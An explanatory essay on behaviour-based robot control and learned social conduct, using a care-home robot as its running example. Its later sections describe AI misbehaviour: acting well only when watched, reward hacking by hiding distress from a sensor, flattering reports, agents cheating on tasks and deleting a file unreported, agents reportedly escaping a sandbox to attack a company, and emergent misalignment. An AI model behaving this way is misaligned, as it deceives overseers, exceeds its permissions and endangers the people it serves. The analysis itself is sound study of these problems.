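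The length of the block also matters for the resident with dementia who calls out most of the day. If she calls every eight seconds, a ten-second block never ends and nobody gets tea. With a five-second block, the delivery layer has control for three seconds out of every eight, and the robot shuttles back and forth. The block length therefore determines how much one resident's calls count against everybody else's tea, though the engineer may think of it as a timing constant.

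The layers allow the robot to keep working after a partial breakdown. If the cry detector stops sending signals, the robot still stops on contact, keeps its distance and makes its deliveries. However, it will still look well behaved, so the staff may not find out for some time that it has stopped responding to cries.

### Adding up pushes and pulls

Arbitration is the method by which a robot ranks or blends competing behaviours. Subsumption is a form of arbitration that mostly ranks them. Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, blended them instead. Each of his behaviours, which he called motor schemas, produces a vector that gives a speed and a direction. The robot adds the vectors and follows the result. The schemas have no fixed layers, and the robot adds and removes them as it detects new obstacles and leaves old ones behind.

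A goal pulls with a constant strength. For an obstacle, Arkin, in *Three-dimensional Motor Schema Based Navigation*, gives this formula:

push = G × (S − d) ÷ (S − R)

Here d is the distance to the centre of the obstacle, R is the obstacle's radius, and S is the distance at which the push begins. G is the gain, which sets how strong the push is. There is no push beyond S, and the push is infinite at R or closer.

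Suppose the care-home robot's goal pulls with strength 1, and a person has a radius of 0.5 metres, a range of 3 metres and a gain of 1.5. The push is then 1.5 × (3 − d) ÷ 2.5. If someone stands directly between the robot and its goal, the speeds work out as follows, with 1 as the robot's normal speed:

| Distance to the person | Push | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0 | 1 |
| 2 m | 0.6 | 0.4 |
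| 1.33 m | 1 | 0 |
| 1 m | 1.2 | −0.2 (backing away) |

The robot slows as it approaches the person and stops about 1.33 metres away. If the person steps towards it, it backs off. Nothing in the robot represents personal space, and the figure 1.33 doesn't appear in its program, though an onlooker would probably say that the robot respects personal space. It would stop just as far from a laundry trolley of the same width. Roboticists call this emergence. Brooks describes it as intelligence that comes from a robot's interactions with the world and from sometimes indirect interactions between its parts, so it can be hard to identify one place in the system as the reason for an action.

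With the same numbers, the robot also follows a slow walker. If she walks at 0.4 of the robot's normal speed, it settles 2 metres behind her, where it moves at the same speed as she does. This is close to what the staff asked for, and nobody had to write a rule about overtaking. But when she pauses for breath, the robot moves slowly to within 1.33 metres of her, which is likely to hurry her.

The halt is also fragile because it requires the push and the pull to be exactly opposed. If the person is ten degrees to one side of the robot's path, the two arrows add up to a sideways speed of 0.17 and almost no forward speed. In an open room, the robot would drift sideways and then go past her. Arkin added a "noise" schema, a weak push in random directions, to free robots from dead spots where the push and the pull cancel out. Whether the robot waits for someone or overtakes her may therefore depend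 on a few degrees or a random nudge, which are unrelated to how steady she is on her feet.

#### What the numbers decide

Small changes to the settings greatly change how close the robot comes to people in the corridor. If the engineer raises the pull of an urgent delivery from 1 to 1.25, the robot stops 0.92 metres from the person. At 1.5, it doesn't stop until it is about to touch them.

Arkin's simulated robot also varied the distance at which an obstacle began to push it away, according to the estimated certainty that the obstacle existed. Above 50% certainty, this distance grew with the certainty, up to a maximum. Suppose the care-home robot detects a man wrapped in a blanket with less certainty, so that his push begins at 2 metres instead of 3. The robot will then halt 1 metre from him. People who are hard to recognise on camera would get less room, although no one decided that they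 should. Arkin advised that a robot should react even to very uncertain evidence where an event could be fatal, which is itself a judgement about how to weigh a false alarm against a death.

Arkin's real robot, HARV, had trouble getting through doorways. He got good results with a gain of 1.3 for moving ahead and 0.7 for avoiding obstacles. By his formula, however, the repulsion from an obstacle would then be at most 0.7 until the robot reached the obstacle's edge. That is weaker than the forward pull of 1.3, so the robot would also drive right up to anyone standing in the doorway.

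### Hard cases in the corridor

Suppose a robot delivering tea comes across a resident who has fallen and is lying silently on the floor. Its range sensors detect her only as an obstacle, so the behaviour that kept it at a distance from her when she was standing now steers it around her, and it continues its delivery. Arkin describes a harmless version of this, in which a robot uses a mailbox as a landmark and the mailbox is also in its way. The avoidance schema treats the mailbox only as something not to hit. Arkin considers this an advantage because each schema needs to extract only the information relevant to its own task.

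The engineer could add a detector for people on the floor and connect it to a pull of strength 1. The robot would then approach the woman, halt 1.33 metres away and do nothing. It also needs a behaviour that calls a nurse. This behaviour would also start whenever a physiotherapist led exercises on the mat, so the engineer would need another behaviour to inhibit it. In cases like this, the engineer has to build exceptions as connections between behaviours, even though behaviours were supposed to avoid the long list of exceptions that rules require.

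Two people can cause a different problem. If they stand 2 metres apart on opposite sides of a wide corridor and the robot comes down the middle, their pushes add up and it halts about 1.8 metres short of the gap between them. But if they walk up to it from either side and each stops a metre away, their pushes, each with a strength of 1.2, act in opposite directions and cancel. The robot then moves off between them at full speed, closer to both than it would stand to either one alone.

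Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, found that the combined push from the two sides of a door frame could turn their robot, CARMEL, away from the opening. The robot could also start to swing from side to side in a narrow corridor. In one run, where a wall jutted out a little, the swings grew until the robot collided. They had switched off its sonar and programmed the obstacles into its memory, so sensor noise did not cause the collision.

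HARV had also swayed from side to side in tight spaces. Arkin blamed its sonar, which took two or three seconds per scan, and expected faster processing to solve the problem. Koren and Borenstein's analysis suggests this would help only partly, because the swinging also depends on the robot's speed and on how slowly its steering motor responds. Under their formula and settings, a robot that goes twice as fast needs about 26% more room. They thought researchers who used slow or simulated robots were missing the problem, and they abandoned the method. None of CARMEL's individual pushes was faulty, so an engineer who tested each behaviour separately wouldn't have found the problem.

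In another case, someone cries out at the far end of the corridor, and a bystander is standing in the way. The cry pulls the robot with strength 1, the bystander pushes it back, and it gets stuck 1.33 metres from the bystander. A pull of 1.5 would get the robot past most people's personal space, but it would also bring the robot right up against the person in distress, who pushes it away with the same gain as everybody else. A little random noise would be a better solution, since it could nudge the robot round the bystander without bringing it closer to anyone.

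Blending works badly when the robot ought to do one thing or the other. If a cry behind it pulls as strongly as the delivery ahead, the two cancel and the robot stands still. If the cry comes from a side corridor at right angles, the robot heads for the corner between the two. Ranking avoids this problem but doesn't allow compromise. A robot that ranks answering cries above making deliveries will abandon a delivery one metre from the door at the faintest cry.

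In all these cases, the robot's priorities and gains contain its values. A utilitarian would explicitly give a bystander's comfort less weight than a cry for help. In this robot, the same judgement is a pull of 1.25 against a gain of 1.5, numbers the engineer may have chosen to get the robot through a doorway. Some behaviour-based robots adjust such numbers from experience, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

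### People who aren't there

Every push in the care-home robot depends on the distance d to something its sensors detect. The robot has no such distance for a resident asleep in room 9 or for someone who will walk down the corridor in an hour. If it spills soup while nobody is near, no behaviour responds, although the next person may slip. A robot that seeks out open space might also settle in front of the fire exit, because the staff keep that area clear.

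Promises are even harder, because behaviour-based systems often avoid keeping track of individuals. Brooks describes Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. Pengi identified an opponent by its relation to the player, for example as the nearest one, and didn't need to know which opponent it was. This is ideal for avoiding collisions, since a robot should avoid the nearest person whoever it is. But if the robot has promised to bring a woman a blanket after lunch, it must bring it to that particular woman, wherever she is by then.

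*Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, makes the general objection that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations. If this is right, a robot that only reacts to its surroundings can't keep a promise or take advice, and much of morality is beyond its abilities.

Behaviour-based roboticists had two replies. The first was that their robots had never been purely reactive. The modules in Brooks's 1986 robot could store data and wait for a set period. An engineer could build a module that stores "blanket, room 9", waits until two o'clock and then starts steering the robot towards the linen room. Pengi could also predict some of the consequences of its actions, such as where a projectile would go.

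The other reply was that a robot can have representations without putting them all in one central model. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reports that recent robots had shown plans, goals and expectations in this way. One example is Toto, which Maja Matarić built at MIT around 1990. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, such as a stretch of wall or a corridor, it assigned a behaviour to it and linked this to the behaviour for the previous landmark. No part of the robot contained the whole map. To send Toto somewhere, a person chose a landmark, and the behaviour for that landmark sent out a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour. Toto then followed the signal's path back to the landmark. It could therefore act on places its sensors couldn't detect at the time.

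A care-home robot built like Toto could label the landmark outside the lounge "wet floor" and warn people there until someone had mopped it. It could also avoid parking by the landmark for the fire exit. The objection therefore holds against purely reactive robots, but not against every behaviour-based robot. The engineer still has to foresee each kind of absent person or delayed harm and represent it in the network. Toto's map represents places, and the robot could not use it to work out that spilled soup is dangerous, or that a promise matters less once the woman has found a blanket herself.

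Arkin added a planner, which the control system could call on to find another route when HARV slowed too much or missed a deadline. He later designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, which checks their actions against explicit rules. Brooks disliked combining reactive control with a separate reasoning system. He thought that this improved the reactive part's performance only slightly and merely postponed the problems of the reasoning part. He hoped that abstract thought would grow out of bodily skill. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences to accomplish more and more abstract tasks, but they had not yet shown that this worked. For the care home, a planner seems the safer choice, because a plan can at least include a resident who is not present.

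### Robots trained from camera to movement

By 2025, several companies were training neural networks end to end, with a single training process shaping everything from camera images to joint movements. Many of these systems also take instructions in ordinary language. They keep Brooks's short route from sensing to action and have no separate map or logical description of the room that an engineer could read, but they lack the small, hand-built behaviours that he tested one at a time.

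Some recent robots again have layers of a sort. Helix, which the American company Figure introduced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, consists of two networks. A large one interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a small one controls the movements 200 times a second. In January 2026, Figure added a third network underneath, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. As in Allen, the fast lower layers don't have to wait for the slow upper ones. The large network passes the small one a list of numbers whose meaning the two learned together in training, whereas Allen's upper layers suppressed lower ones through wires.

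Robot designers have also returned to planning. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, released in April 2025, first generates a description of its next step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses one model to plan and another to act. These robots can do something close to sensing, planning and acting without Shakey's long pauses, and a planner trained on a great deal of text may well connect spilled soup with a fall.

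The engineers lose the ability to find the values in the control system. If a robot of this kind halts 1.33 metres from a resident, the distance comes from its training data, for example from how close the people who demonstrated the task tended to go. The engineers have no gain of 1.5 to look up and change. The manager could tell the robot to keep further away, or the company could collect new demonstrations, but neither could calculate the new distance in advance, as they could with Arkin's formula.

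Developers still keep some control outside the trained network. When Google DeepMind announced its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said that engineers could connect them to separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit the force of contact. In the care home, these controllers would do the job of the bumper in layer 0, which stops the wheels whatever commands the higher layers send.

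## Behaviour-based robots that learn social conduct

In the corridor examples, the engineer chose the gain that kept the care-home robot 1.33 metres from people and how many seconds a cry delayed a delivery. A behaviour-based robot can also adjust such settings from experience while its behaviours stay the same.

Learning can change when a behaviour switches on. The care-home robot might at first approach every cry, and later approach only when no nurse is in the room. Learning can also change a behaviour's strength. If each flinch slightly raises the gain for avoiding people, the robot will stop 1.75 metres away from them once the gain has risen from 1.5 to 2. Learning can also change a behaviour's rank, so that a robot scolded for driving past a cry comes to put cries above deliveries. But scolding can't create a behaviour for calling a nurse if the robot doesn't already have one.

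### Learning when to move a leg

The first well-known example, described in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990), was a six-legged robot that learned to coordinate its legs to walk forward. It already had a behaviour for swinging each leg. A trailing wheel produced positive feedback when the robot moved forward, and switches under its belly produced negative feedback when it fell. Each behaviour recorded the feedback that came while it was active and gradually learned the conditions under which positive feedback was likely and negative feedback unlikely, without a central program to work out a gait. The robot arrived at a tripod gait, in which three legs hold the body up while the other three swing.

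The same method could teach the care-home robot when to approach a cry. Suppose it has approached 40 times, and the staff praised it 20 times and scolded it 20 times. The behaviour looks useless on those totals, but the robot also recorded whether a nurse was in the room. It was praised in 2 of the 20 cases with a nurse present and in 18 of the 20 without one. If it now approaches only when no nurse is present, nine approaches in ten will earn praise. The robot could find this condition only because the engineer had given it a way to detect nurses.

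Some of the success with the six-legged robot probably came from its body. Taylor, in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and still stand on a stable triangle, but a four-legged robot has only three legs on the ground when it lifts one, and it falls if its weight isn't over them.

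### Four robots and a pile of pucks

Maja Matarić, who had built the landmark-following robot Toto, wanted robots to learn how to behave towards one another. In an interview with Discover (1995), she argued for putting robots in societies where they could learn from each other, as seagulls, baboons and people do.

Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, started with a task that each robot could pursue selfishly. Up to four small wheeled robots had to find pucks in a cramped arena and take them to a home area. Matarić built in reflexes for grasping a puck between the fingers, dropping it on reaching home, and avoiding anything too close. She didn't want the robots to learn avoidance by trial and error, because they could damage themselves and because avoidance seems to be innate in animals. The robots also had four ready-made behaviours: wandering, spreading out, going home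 and resting.

What they had to learn was which of the four to use in each of 16 situations. Four yes-or-no conditions defined these situations: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock said it was night. Matarić had worked out the best choices by hand, so she could measure how many of them a robot found in 15 minutes. She compared three reward schemes, with 20 trials of each:

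| What the robot got reward or punishment for | Share of the best choices it learned |
|---|---|
| Bringing a puck home | At most a third |
| Several events, such as picking up a puck, dropping it in the wrong place, or waking up away from home | At least half |
| The same events, plus progress away from nearby robots and progress towards home with a puck | At least two-thirds |

The first scheme also used a different learning rule, Q-learning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Still, the robots learned more when the designer told them more about what counted as progress. They also got in each other's way, and each one took longer to learn when more of them were learning at once. Matarić thought they would do better if they gave way to each other.

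Matarić (1997) reports an experiment in which four robots learned when to stop for another robot and when to proceed, and when to send a message about the location of pucks and when to follow one. Their job was to collect pucks, and they had the necessary behaviours from the start. They could detect six conditions, including "near pucks", "too near another robot" and "message received". Sixty per cent of the time, a robot chose the behaviour that had worked best so far. It chose a random one 10% of the time and followed the latest message the remaining 30%.

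The robots couldn't tell what another robot was doing from their infrared sensors and bumpers, so each one broadcast its current behaviour and reward by radio to any robot nearby. Each robot then had three sources of reinforcement: its own progress, copying a neighbour's behaviour, and a share of the reward a neighbour had just earned. When one robot stopped and a second drove past it and reached its goal, the second radioed part of its reward to the first. A robot that announced the location of some pucks received a share of the reward when others went there and found them.

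All four robots learned both social rules in over 90% of the trials, after 20 to 25 minutes on average. They collected pucks individually when they were apart, and yielded and shared information when they were close together. According to Matarić, the group then needed less time to collect a fixed number of pucks. She does not report the collection times, or any results for robots trained the same way without the shared reward.

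### Why giving way doesn't pay

Simple arithmetic suggests that robots without shared reward would have found it hard to learn to yield. Suppose two robots with pucks meet at the entrance to the home area. If both drive on, they usually jam, and each gets through without delay in only 30% of such meetings. If one stops, the other gets through in 90%. Getting through earns 1 point, which the robot credits to whatever it was doing at that moment. These are the average rewards:

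| This robot | The other robot | Its own reward | With the other's reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Drives on | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drives on | Stops | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stops | Drives on | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |

A robot that learns only from its own reward does better to drive on, whatever the other robot does. Both robots learn this, and together they earn 0.6 points per meeting when they could have earned 0.9. If the other's reward is added to its own, a robot does better to stop when the other drives on and to drive on when the other stops. Two robots that are equally ready to stop could wait for each other forever, but noise in the sensors and motors of Matarić's robots broke the tie.

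The yielding robot eventually gets home, and a method such as Q-learning can in principle pass some of that later reward back to the decision to stop. This didn't help in the 1994 experiment, because what a robot did next depended so much on which other robots it met that no regular sequence led from one behaviour to a later reward.

The size of the share matters too. Suppose a robot receives a fraction s of the other's reward. If the other robot drives on, stopping earns 0.9s and driving on earns 0.3 + 0.3s. Stopping is better only if s is more than a half, so with a share of 40% these robots would go on jamming the entrance.

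Matarić's robots learned when to stop and when to send a message without being given explicit rules for either. But Matarić had already settled the moral part of the problem by making another robot's success count as a robot's own, so yielding was not a sacrifice by the robot's own measure. She also helped information sharing along by programming the robots to follow the latest message 30% of the time, whether or not they had learned to. When one robot announced a pile of pucks, others were therefore likely to respond.

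Learning from each other was much easier for these robots than it is for seagulls or baboons. A watching baboon has to work out what another is doing and whether it turned out well, while the robots received both facts by radio. Copying also made sense because two robots in the same place with the same job would probably get the same reward for the same act. A care-home robot that copied a nurse could not assume it would get the same reward, since residents may welcome a nurse's hand on their arm but dislike a robot's gripper.

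### Taking turns

Robots can also learn to coordinate without sharing any reward. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, tested this with a game called the Battle of the Exes. In the game, two people who have just broken up take coffee breaks at the same time in a neighbourhood with one great café and one average one. If both go to the same café, neither enjoys the break.

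In the simulation, two wheeled agents start each round facing a large reward spot and a small one. The small spot is worth 1 point. The large spot is worth 4 points in the high-stakes version and 2 in the low-stakes version. The round ends when either agent reaches a spot. If both agents are at the same spot when the round ends, neither gets any points.

Each agent has two layers. The lower layer consists of reflexes, modelled on Braitenberg's vehicles, that pull the agent towards both spots and steer it away from the other agent.

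The upper layer learns by reinforcement. Its only input before each round is whether the agent got the large reward, the small one or nothing in the previous round. It then chooses to go for the large spot, go for the small spot or leave everything to the reflexes. If it chooses a spot, it switches off the pull towards the other one but leaves avoidance on.

At first, each choice has a probability of one third. A choice that turns out better than expected becomes more likely the next time the agent is in the same situation, and the agent forms a habit faster when more points are at stake. By the published formula, an agent that goes for the large spot and gets 4 points on its first try has a 58% chance of making that choice when the situation recurs. If the large spot is worth only 2 points, the chance is 49%.

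Freire and colleagues ran 50 pairs in each version of the game, then removed one layer at a time. These are the high-stakes results, with those of human players for comparison:

| Players | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with both layers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| Reflexes only | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Learning only | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

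Efficiency is the share of the available points that the pair earned. Fairness is 1 if both got the large reward equally often. Surprise measures how hard the next result is to predict, so a firm convention gives a low score. The fairness scores for the single layers are less reliable than they look, because they leave out the many rounds that ended in a tie.

A round without a tie awards all its points, so an efficiency of 0.46 means that more than half the rounds were ties. Two agents that each tossed a coin to choose a spot would tie half the time. The learning layer on its own was therefore no better than choosing at random, at least within the 50 rounds of the game. The built-in avoidance made the learning layer useful. When both agents headed for the large spot, avoidance often turned one aside, so that one got 4 points and the other got 1, and both had a result to learn from.

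Some pairs settled into a convention. In one pair that Freire and colleagues give as an example, the agents took turns at the large spot. In another, one agent took the large reward round after round and its partner took the small one. Freire and colleagues don't say how many pairs ended up in each arrangement. Over two rounds, turn-taking gives each agent 5 points, while dominance gives one agent 8 and the other 2. Both arrangements total 10 points, so they are equally efficient, and nothing in the learning rule favours the fairer one.

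The agents learned to take turns in the sense that nobody instructed them to alternate. But alternating requires an agent to know who did well last time, and that is the only fact the designers let the upper layer use. If they had given it the position of the large spot instead, a pair could have learned that one agent always goes left, but not to take turns. The designers also tuned the learning rates and other settings to match human results, which partly explains the similarity to people. Even then, the agents' conventions were much less stable than people's. Freire and colleagues suggest that a person can grasp turn-taking as a whole, whereas the agent has to learn separately what to do after winning and after losing.

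The human players came from an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (2016). They point out that people drive on an agreed side of the road but get through a busy marketplace by dodging one another, without any agreement. In their game, people who could change course along the way relied on dodging when the stakes were low and formed steadier conventions when the stakes were high. Similarly, the agents relied on their reflexes in fewer rounds as the large reward rose from 1 point to 32. The same division might be useful in a care home, with dodging for most of the corridor and a firm convention for the lift, where a collision could break someone's hip.

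### A new partner or a new job

We would hesitate to call a person polite if they gave way only to one colleague and only during one task. Neither Matarić nor Freire and colleagues report testing their robots or agents with an unfamiliar partner or on a different task, but the designs allow some predictions.

The agents cannot tell when their partner has changed, so they keep their old habits. An agent that has learned to take turns goes for the small reward after getting the large one, and for the large reward after getting the small one. If its new partner also takes turns, they coordinate immediately, provided that one got the large reward in its last game and the other got the small one. If both got the large reward, both now head for the small one, though reflexes or further learning will probably resolve this within a few rounds. A partner that always takes the large reward is harder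 to coordinate with, because the turn-taker has to compete for that reward whenever its turn comes. Two agents that have each learned to accept the small reward will compete for 1 point and leave the 4 points unclaimed.

A second experiment in Matarić's 1997 paper shows how closely a skill can depend on a partner. Two six-legged robots had to push a box to a light, and the box was too big for either to manage alone. They pooled their sensor readings by radio, took turns choosing an action for both, and learned to deliver the box in over 85% of the trials, in 7.3 minutes on average. But one became a left-pusher and the other a right-pusher. Two left-pushers from different teams would have to learn the task again, even though each had already learned to cooperate. Matarić suggests that adding a variable for the side of the box could make the skill more general.

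Robots that learned to yield are vulnerable to a partner that doesn't radio its reward. Stopping then earns nothing again, as in the third column of the table of meetings, while driving on earns at least 0.3, so a robot that is still learning should gradually stop yielding. An engineer could prevent this by switching learning off, but the robot would then keep yielding to a machine that never yields to it.

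Yielding might transfer to a new task better than to a new partner. The robots learned to yield when "too near another robot", which can happen just as easily when they carry meal trays as when they carry pucks. Sharing information is tied to pucks, so it would need new training and, in some jobs, a new motive. A robot that announces a pile of pucks still has plenty to collect, and it benefits from what the others find. But if it announced the only free charging point in the building, it could lose its place there, and the experiment gives no reason to expect it to share that information.

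The term "yielding" also overstates what the robots learned, which was to stop. Stopping leaves room for others to pass in an open arena, but it blocks a doorway, where a resident with a walking frame would much prefer the robot to back out. A robot that understood the purpose of yielding could work this out, whereas one that has only linked "too near" to "stop" would have to learn it separately from people's annoyed reactions.

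### Giving way to people

A resident gives the robot no explicit reward, so it has to infer from her reactions whether it did well. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2020) surveyed studies in which physical robots learned while interacting with real users. They consider reinforcement learning a natural fit for such robots because both depend on interaction.

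In 2005, Noriaki Mitsunaga and colleagues in Japan tried this with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie already knew how to approach someone, talk and gesture. It had to learn the strength and timing of its behaviour: how close to stand, how much to meet the person's eyes, and how fast and when to move. Nobody told it whether it was doing well. The researchers assumed that people fidget and look away when uncomfortable, so the robot's reward went up when the person looked at it and down when the person shifted about. In an experiment with twelve people, the robot adapted to individual preferences.

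This would solve a problem for the care home, where one resident may want the robot at arm's length and another may want it across the room. The engineer would not have to choose a single gain for everyone, but she would still have to decide what counts as discomfort. A resident with Parkinson's disease may shake all day, so the robot would keep moving away from him even if he enjoyed its company. A frightened woman might sit still and stare at the robot. With Robovie's reward, the robot would treat this as a sign of comfort and learn to stay close to her.

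In 2017, Yu Fan Chen, Michael Everett, Miao Liu and Jonathan How at MIT argued that it is difficult to specify exactly how people move around each other but fairly easy to specify what they shouldn't do. Their simulated agents first learned to reach their goals without colliding. The agents developed passing habits in the process, but these didn't reliably match human ones. The researchers then added a small penalty for breaking a custom, such as passing on the wrong side. A robotic vehicle using the resulting policy drove at walking pace among many pedestrians.

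The penalty determined which side the agents learned to pass on, and the researchers could have taught them the opposite custom by reversing it. The agents had to learn for themselves how to follow the custom while several people were moving at once, which would have been very hard to write down as rules. The vehicle would be less well prepared for the care home, where many residents walk along whichever wall has the handrail. A robot that kept strictly to its own side would sooner or later meet a resident head-on, and under the custom it had learned, the resident should be the one to move.

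## How learned and reactive conduct goes wrong

A robot that keeps to its own side of the corridor, and so meets a resident head-on, has at least learned the custom its designers rewarded. A robot can also learn something quite different while appearing to behave well in training.

### The robot that avoids the supervisor

Suppose the care home has no reliable distress sensor, so a supervisor punishes the robot by hand. If she sees it pass a resident too closely, she presses a button that sends it −1. When she is somewhere else, it passes just as closely and receives 0. The robot can learn from two cues, the close pass and the supervisor's presence. If passes with and without her alternate, both links start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives these results:

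| Close passes so far | Link for close passing | Link for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (supervisor present) | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 (supervisor absent) | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 20 | −0.09 | −0.83 |
| 40 | −0.02 | −0.96 |

Errors change both links equally when the supervisor is present, but when she is absent only the close-passing link changes, and it weakens. Over time the close-passing link tends to 0 and the supervisor link to −1. The robot's predictions are then correct whether or not she is there, so learning stops. The robot has learned the supervisor as a proxy cue in place of the close pass, so it will keep away from her and squeeze past the residents.

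The calculation leaves out the times when the supervisor is present and the robot keeps its distance. If these are as common as the other two cases, both links hover between about −0.29 and −0.42. The robot then predicts some punishment whenever it sees her and some for any close pass, although it is punished only when both occur together. A sum of two links can't represent this, but a Q-table with separate entries for "supervisor present" and "supervisor absent" can. Its more accurate predictions would make the residents no safer, because the robot would keep its distance while she was there and push past everyone once she had left.

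The remedy is to break the connection between the cue and the punishment. If every close pass earns −1, whether or not the supervisor is there, the link for close passing moves to −1 and the link for the supervisor moves to 0. Somebody has to notice the connection first, which isn't always easy. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of the signs of disease. OpenAI also describes the problem of the robot that behaves only when watched, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents whatever is grading it and does what it predicts the grader will reward.

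### Goals that carry over

In 2022, researchers used the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. Similarly, a delivery robot that had always found the medicine trolley beside the lift might keep going to the lift after staff moved the trolley.

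In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such goals depend on the order of training. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a small maze. Many of the agents then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps. Afterwards the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

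Most agents had fairly consistent preferences, rather than wandering at random or pursuing their latest goal. A single score per object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs left out when the scores were calculated. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them.

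If the two goals did share a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, and Brown and Young say theories of associative learning partly inspired their model of the process. The model has only a few variables and predicted the agents' preferences quite well from their training history. Mazes are very different from care-home corridors, but the result gives engineers a reason to ask what a robot learned before it came to the care home. A habit learned in a warehouse could survive retraining and also weaken what the robot learns in the care home.

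### Earning the reward without doing the job

Designers can only reward what they measure, and a learning system can get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. This is called reward hacking. In a well-known early case, which Anthropic describes in a post on reward tampering, an AI playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more by circling the checkpoints endlessly.

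The care-home robot could learn to use its chime to hide distress from its sensor. It gains 2 for pushing past a resident, which frightens the resident in 30% of cases. With a penalty of 8 for recorded distress, pushing past averages 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, so the robot waits. If ringing the chime drowns out two cries in three, the sensor records distress in only 10% of cases, and pushing past with the chime on averages 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1.2. The robot will then learn to ring the chime and push past. The penalty would have to exceed 20 to stop this, three times the threshold without the chime. A second sensor that the chime doesn't affect would be a better solution, but only until the robot found a way round that sensor too.

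Gray Swan, an American AI security company, began publishing results for current language-model agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

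| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, so the figures also depend heavily on the tasks. Such tests may also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' actions can miss cases.

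Even if agents rarely misbehave, serious incidents may still occur when there are many of them. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Developers respond by repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic says it is doing this, but that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

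#### Pleasing the rater

When people's approval is the reward, a robot can hack it through flattery. Suppose the robot writes a report each night and the manager rates different versions. She slightly prefers to read that everyone slept well, and chooses the reassuring version over the accurate one 60% of the time. By the formula for reward models, the reassuring version then scores about 0.41 points higher. A robot that always picks the higher-scoring version will write a reassuring report every night, even though the manager's preference is slight. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

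*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research showing that models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with their users' views, which is usually called sycophancy. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports from users about misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier labelled 328 of them as sycophancy. The care home could reduce the problem by having the morning nurse rate the report after she has seen the residents, because she, unlike the manager, would know whether it was true.

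### Narrow training, broad misconduct

If a robot with a Q-table learns to cheat at deliveries, its conduct at the lift stays the same. A neural network, however, uses the same internal features for many tasks, so training it on one can change its conduct in others.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and trained the model on wrong answers, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Asked for quick ways to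 make money, the original model suggested freelance work, while a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

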